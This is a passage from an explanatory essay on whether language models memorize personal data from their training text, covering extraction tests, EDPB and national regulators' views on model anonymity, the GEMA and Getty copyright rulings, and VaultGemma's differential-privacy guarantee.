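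Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8, but their non-members were texts written after the model's training, so the attack may have been detecting the age of the text. The Wikipedia comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* is open to a similar objection. The 2024 passages may have been harder for OLMo to complete because they describe newer events, in which case guessing would account for more than a quarter of the ten-token matches.

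### What a failed attack proves

With a proper comparison, a successful extraction proves that a model has memorized a text and that somebody can recover it with a known amount of effort. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the model may still have memorized some text. Audits of differential privacy that find no violation have the same limitation.

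An attack can also appear to fail if only exact matches count. When Cooper and colleagues allowed small differences in wording in their March 2026 study, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the chance of extraction rose from zero to more than 85%. A reworded diagnosis still reveals Alice's illness, although a phone number with one wrong digit would lead to somebody else.

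Output filters can hide memorized text in the same way. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which a filter blocked every exact match with the training data, but the model still produced memorized information in slightly altered form. A good filter counts in a hospital's favour as long as outsiders can reach the model only through the hospital's service. Anyone who obtains the parameters can run the model without the filter.

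Failed attacks are still some evidence that a model meets a standard such as HIPAA's "very small" risk, provided that the hospital works out how much risk they rule out. If it tries to extract the notes of 1,000 randomly chosen patients and gets nothing, it can be 95% confident that the same attack would work on fewer than about 0.3% of its patients. If it has a million patients, almost 3,000 could still be exposed. It would learn more by also testing patients whose unusual histories recur across many notes, because the attack is most likely to work on them.

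## When a trained model counts as anonymous

A hospital that trains a language model on its patients' notes must comply with the GDPR during training. The GDPR also applies to the finished model if its parameters are personal data, and the hospital then needs a legal basis to keep, use or share the model. The GDPR does not apply to the model if it is anonymous.

Making a model anonymous can also limit the consequences of an earlier violation. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), if a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data but then makes the model anonymous, the violation should not affect whether operating it later is lawful.

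### Two conditions

The Irish data protection authority requested the opinion in September 2024 because national authorities had no common position on AI models. It asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In December the EDPB answered that this is not always the case and that authorities have to assess each model individually.

Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data from the training set. One example is a model that imitates a particular person's voice. For any other model, the likelihood of two events must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

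1. Someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model, for example by analysing its parameters.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

Both conditions cover only the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If the hospital offers its model through a website, outsiders can normally only send queries. The EDPB still expects the hospital to consider direct access to the model, including unauthorised access.

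The opinion is less clear about guesses. It says people may obtain inaccurate personal data from a model because its outputs are statistical inferences. If the hospital's model outputs "diabetes" for every patient, its output about Alice does not depend on her notes, so it would not count as a leak under differential privacy. The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation would probably lead to the same result.

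### What authorities should examine

The EDPB lists evidence that can support a claim that a model is anonymous. No item is decisive, and developers may use other approaches that protect people equally well.

| Area | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Steps to avoid or limit the collection of personal data |
| Data preparation | Pseudonymisation, and filters that remove irrelevant personal data |
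| Training | Methods that reduce overfitting, and privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy |
| Outputs | Measures that make it harder to obtain personal data through queries |
| Engineering | Audits, code reviews and a theoretical analysis of the chosen measures |
| Attack tests | Membership inference, reproduction of training data, and reconstruction |
| Documentation | Assumed attackers, test results and remaining risks |

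The opinion introduces privacy-preserving techniques with the word "crucially" and gives differential privacy as its example. But it doesn't specify a value of ε or a privacy unit, so a developer cannot satisfy an authority merely by reporting that it used differential privacy.

The EDPB is also cautious about attack tests, because passing them is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. The amount of testing expected can depend on who has access, so an authority may expect more for a public model than for one that only employees can use.

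The developer bears the burden of proof. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything from the model.

### The Hamburg thesis

Five months before the opinion, the data protection authority (DPA) of the German city-state of Hamburg had argued that large language models store no personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that storing such a model is therefore not processing under the GDPR. On this view, a company could use a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully, and people could not demand that their data be deleted from the model itself. Training a model and producing output about people would still have to comply with the law.

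The first argument is that a model processes names as tokens, which are often only fragments of words. It receives "Mia Müller" as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training it learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. In the authority's view, this is a fact about language and not about Mia Müller. It contrasts tokens with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which are meant to identify a particular device or vehicle and, through it, a person. The Danish authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

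This is a reasonable account of what a model learns from most of its training text. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorized only a tiny share of the passages that Cooper and colleagues sampled from a large collection of books. But it does not follow that a model stores nothing else. A text file also consists of numbers that stand for letters, and no single letter relates to Mia Müller, so the question is whether their arrangement preserves information about her. If the hospital's model can continue Alice's notes but not comparable notes that the hospital withheld from training, its parameters contain information about Alice, however widely that information is spread among them.

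The Hamburg authority's second argument is that extraction may not be a means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. It points out that a model can produce a true statement by coincidence, and that an attacker needs the original training data to tell a memorized statement from an invented one. Attacks also require expertise and time, and German law might prohibit them.

Later research supports the warning about coincidence. Luo and colleagues found that models could guess many of the email addresses and phone numbers they seemed to have memorized. The claim about effort is much weaker. Even before the Hamburg paper, researchers had cheaply extracted training data from ChatGPT, and in 2025 others recovered most of a novel from commercial services. An attacker can often check a phone number without seeing the training data. Someone who receives Alice's diagnosis by accident has made no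 special effort and has probably broken no law.

Other German authorities have been more cautious. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority considers that a person may be identifiable from data encoded as numbers, so providers must assess whether their models could output personal data to outsiders, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

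The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) proposes a compromise, in which a model's anonymity depends on who writes the prompts and has access to the output. The same model could then be anonymous for a company that uses it only to correct spelling in its own letters, but personal data for a company that uses it to look people up. This proposal resembles the relative approach that the EU's highest court later took in *EDPS v SRB*. It is harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't know what prompts people will write.

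### The French method

The French regulator, CNIL, turned the opinion into a procedure for developers. It published its guidance in July 2025 (Bouguettaya, *CNIL’s latest AI guidance sets practical standards*), and an English version followed in January 2026.

Under CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), developers start by looking for signs that a model may have memorized personal data. These include names or exact birth dates in the training data, rare or repeated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and training without a formal guarantee such as differential privacy. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is safe.

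One of CNIL's examples is a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer from air pollution, using patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Few patients come from certain areas, so the model may give these patients unusual scores. An attacker might use the scores to find out whether such a patient has cancer. CNIL considers the rare records sufficient reason to test the model, although it produces risk scores rather than text.

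CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In another example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public web pages and fine-tunes it on medical reports in which codes replace names. Simple queries then recover personal data from the web pages, so the model is not anonymous. The hospital can stop testing there and assume the medical reports are equally exposed, or continue testing to estimate the risk to patients separately.

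Even if a model is not anonymous, using a system built around it may fall outside the GDPR if the system filters outputs, limits access and prevents anyone from recovering the model. CNIL always requires attack tests to support this claim. The hospital's chatbot could therefore be anonymous for outside researchers while the parameters on the hospital's server remain personal data.

If somebody later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model. The developer may escape liability if it tested and documented the model properly, the extraction relied on a new technique that it could not have foreseen, and it responded correctly. A formal guarantee has an advantage here because a new attack cannot invalidate a correct proof.

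### Whether parameters contain a song or a photograph

Courts have answered a related question in copyright cases, which is whether a model contains a copy of a protected work. If it does, the developer may be liable. In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached opposite conclusions within a week.

The German case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, concerned the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, which manages music rights, had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with online search switched off. In Munich Regional Court I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges compared the answers with the originals and found that the models had memorized the lyrics. The texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

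OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs. To show this, it presented a prompt with 13 small riddles whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this supported GEMA's case, because GEMA's questions had contained no instructions nearly that detailed.

The court then held that the memorized lyrics were copies. It compared the parameters to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but still counts as a copy, and to a type of JPEG that spreads an image's information throughout the file. GEMA did not have to identify which parameters held which song. This reasoning contradicts the Hamburg authority's argument about tokens, although the court was interpreting a different law. An appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

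In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) prohibited the music generator company Suno from reproducing six songs in Germany by storing parameters in a model. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's lyrics, title and style, but not its melody. According to the court's statement of facts, they submitted the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song, and GEMA chose the output that showed the infringement most clearly. A single match in 176 attempts is weaker evidence of what an ordinary user would receive than a match in a few attempts, but it can still be good evidence of memorization if the melody is too distinctive to arise by chance.

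The English case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concerned Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty, which licenses photographs, argued that the model was itself an infringing copy because its developer had copied photographs to train it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes her finding that the model's parameters "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features.

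The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, while the English judge found that the model did not store Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal.

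The EU's highest court may clarify the position in C-250/25, a Hungarian case about Google's Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright. A ruling on responses might not settle what the model's parameters contain.

Data protection authorities could borrow the Munich court's method of asking simple questions, comparing the answers with the training data and ruling out chance, but the legal tests differ. Copyright protects a particular form of expression, so a model that paraphrases Alice's notes might not copy them but would still reveal her diagnosis. The Munich court used simple prompts only to prove memorization, whereas under the EDPB's conditions the effort needed to obtain the data is part of the test. A model could therefore have memorized a patient's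 notes and still be anonymous if nobody could realistically retrieve them.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Plaintiffs who want to prove what a model reproduces may also need its users' conversations. *The New York Times* and other news publishers, which are suing OpenAI in U.S. federal court, asked for a sample of ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot had repeated their articles. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang confirmed her order in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in January 2026.

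The judges found that OpenAI's de-identification of the logs and a protective order together gave users sufficient privacy protection. The order restricts who may see the conversations and what they may do with them. The judges did not have to find that the conversations were anonymous, because they were deciding what one side in a lawsuit must give the other, which depends on relevance and proportionality.

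The conversations were probably not all anonymous in the European sense. A person who describes a divorce, an employer and a rare illness in one conversation may be recognisable even without a name, as Thelma Arnold was from her AOL searches. The protective order compensates for some of this risk because few people have access and a court can punish violations, which makes the order more like a legal ban than a private contract.

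Differential privacy could have answered part of the publishers' question. OpenAI could have counted the conversations that repeat an article, including at most 100 per user, and added Laplace noise with ε = 1 for each user. The noise would have changed the count by 100 on average, which hardly matters in a sample of 20 million. But the publishers also wanted to examine what ChatGPT had written, which they could not do with a noisy count.

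### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. When Google released it in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model of its kind. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe training on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific articles. Their software joined or split these documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, then repeated the following steps 100,000 times:

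1. It picked about 518,000 sequences at random.
2. For each sequence, it calculated how the parameters should change to predict that text better, and shrank any change that exceeded a fixed size.
3. It added up the changes, added random noise and adjusted the parameters.

The noise is large enough to obscure one sequence's contribution but not patterns that thousands of sequences share. The resulting guarantee has one sequence as its privacy unit, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

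This protection considerably reduces the model's quality. The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy, Google's newer Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
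| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older training recipe of Gemma 2. The large drop in general knowledge is still expected, since differential privacy is designed to stop a model from learning anything that only one text contains. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) treats invented facts as another drawback of private training.

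### One person in many sequences

Suppose a web page in VaultGemma's training data gives Alice's nine-digit social security number, and nothing else in the data reveals it. An attacker without the model has a one in a billion chance of guessing the number. If the number appears in only one training sequence, access to the model can raise this chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion.

Under group privacy, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number appears in more sequences. Training can also repeat data, because Google's software could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

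| Sequences with the number | ε | δ | Highest chance of guessing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 in ten billion | 7.5 in a billion |
| 7 | 14 | 0.002% | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.8% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | No limit | No limit |

At 13 sequences, the formula for δ gives a number above 1, so there is no longer any limit. These figures come from a general rule that covers every differentially private program. A calculation based on VaultGemma's own noise might give lower figures, but Sinha and colleagues report only the guarantee for a single sequence.

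Even for one sequence, the stated ε and δ alone do not rule out publication of the training text. VaultGemma's thirteen trillion training tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences. A program that published one of them at random would have a δ of about 0.8 in ten billion, so it would satisfy the same guarantee as VaultGemma. Google's training method does not publish sequences, but a regulator has to examine the method to know this.

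### VaultGemma under the EDPB's conditions

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to the model's parameters, so it limits what someone can learn either by downloading and analysing the model or by asking it questions. This makes it relevant to both of the EDPB's conditions, whereas an output filter would help only with the second.

For a person who appears in only one sequence, Google has a strong argument that nobody will extract a long or unpredictable text. The argument is weaker for facts that are easy to guess. With ε = 2, an attacker who thinks it 10% likely that Alice has diabetes could become up to 45% sure. The attacker might need to know almost everything else in the training data to become that sure, so an authority could still consider the real likelihood insignificant. However, it would need evidence beyond the theorem to reach that conclusion.

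Sinha and colleagues at Google also ran the usual test of discoverable extraction on the model, using about a million training texts and 50 tokens of context. They found no exact or near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized some text. If the texts had been a random sample, this result would show with 95% confidence that the same attack works on fewer than about three sequences in a million, which could still be about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion training sequences. The sample was instead spread evenly across the data sources, and it did not focus on people who appear many times, for whom the formal guarantee is weakest.

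If a person appears in ten training sequences, an authority would have to rely mostly on attack tests, and if they appear in a thousand, entirely on them. Removing duplicates, as CNIL recommends, would help if the sequences were copies of the same page, but not if they came from different articles that mention the same person.

Famous people pose the clearest problem. A model that correctly answers who wrote the Harry Potter novels provides personal data about J.K. Rowling, even though the fact is public. VaultGemma answers 11% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and some of those answers are almost certainly about living people. The EDPB requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data to be insignificant for every person in the training data. On a literal reading, VaultGemma fails the second condition, as would any general-purpose model that can name the current heads of government. Its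 guarantee could still help Google show that people rarely mentioned in the training data are protected.

The hospital is in a better position because it knows which notes belong to which patient. It could treat all of a patient's notes as one contribution, cap that contribution in each training step and prove ε = 1 per patient. Passages that doctors copy from one note to the next wouldn't weaken the guarantee. But if the hospital started from an ordinary language model, the guarantee would cover only the hospital's notes, and people in the web data used to train the original model would remain exposed. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

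If the hospital started from VaultGemma, both stages of training would have a guarantee, but the model might not be good enough to draft medical reports. The hospital would also have to remove doctors' names before training, because a guarantee of ε = 1 per patient would give almost no formal protection to a doctor whose name appears in the notes of 1,000 patients.
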